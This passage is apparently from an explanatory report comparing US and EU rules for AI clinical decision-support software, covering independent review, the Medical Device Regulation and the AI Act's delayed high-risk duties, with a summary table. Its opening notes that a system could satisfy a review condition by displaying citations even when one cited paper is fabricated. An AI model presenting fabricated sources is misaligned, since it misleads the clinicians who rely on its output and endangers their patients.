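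Independent review is a condition for the exemption, but it does not require every doctor to read the sources. A system could meet this condition by showing its citations clearly, even if one of the cited papers is fabricated.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that its maker intends for use in diagnosis or treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The maker must also evaluate the clinical evidence, manage risks and monitor the product in use. A simple literature search tool generally falls outside the regulation. The regulation doesn't specifically require citations or a clinician's review of each answer.

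The EU's AI Act sets specific duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Makers must build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can understand, question and override its output. The act also requires measures to make users aware that people tend to rely too heavily on AI. Hospitals and other users must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it.

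None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The act, as passed in 2024, set them to start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from their direct scope.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Sources | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act | Binding | Basis for recommendations must be open to review | Professionals must be able to review it, as a condition for the exemption |
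| FDA guidance, 2026 | Not binding | Describe data, methods and limits | Allow enough time and information for review |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Clinical evidence for the product, no specific rule on citations | No specific rule for each answer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Passed, but not yet in force for medical devices | Logs and instructions for use | Trained people who can override the system |
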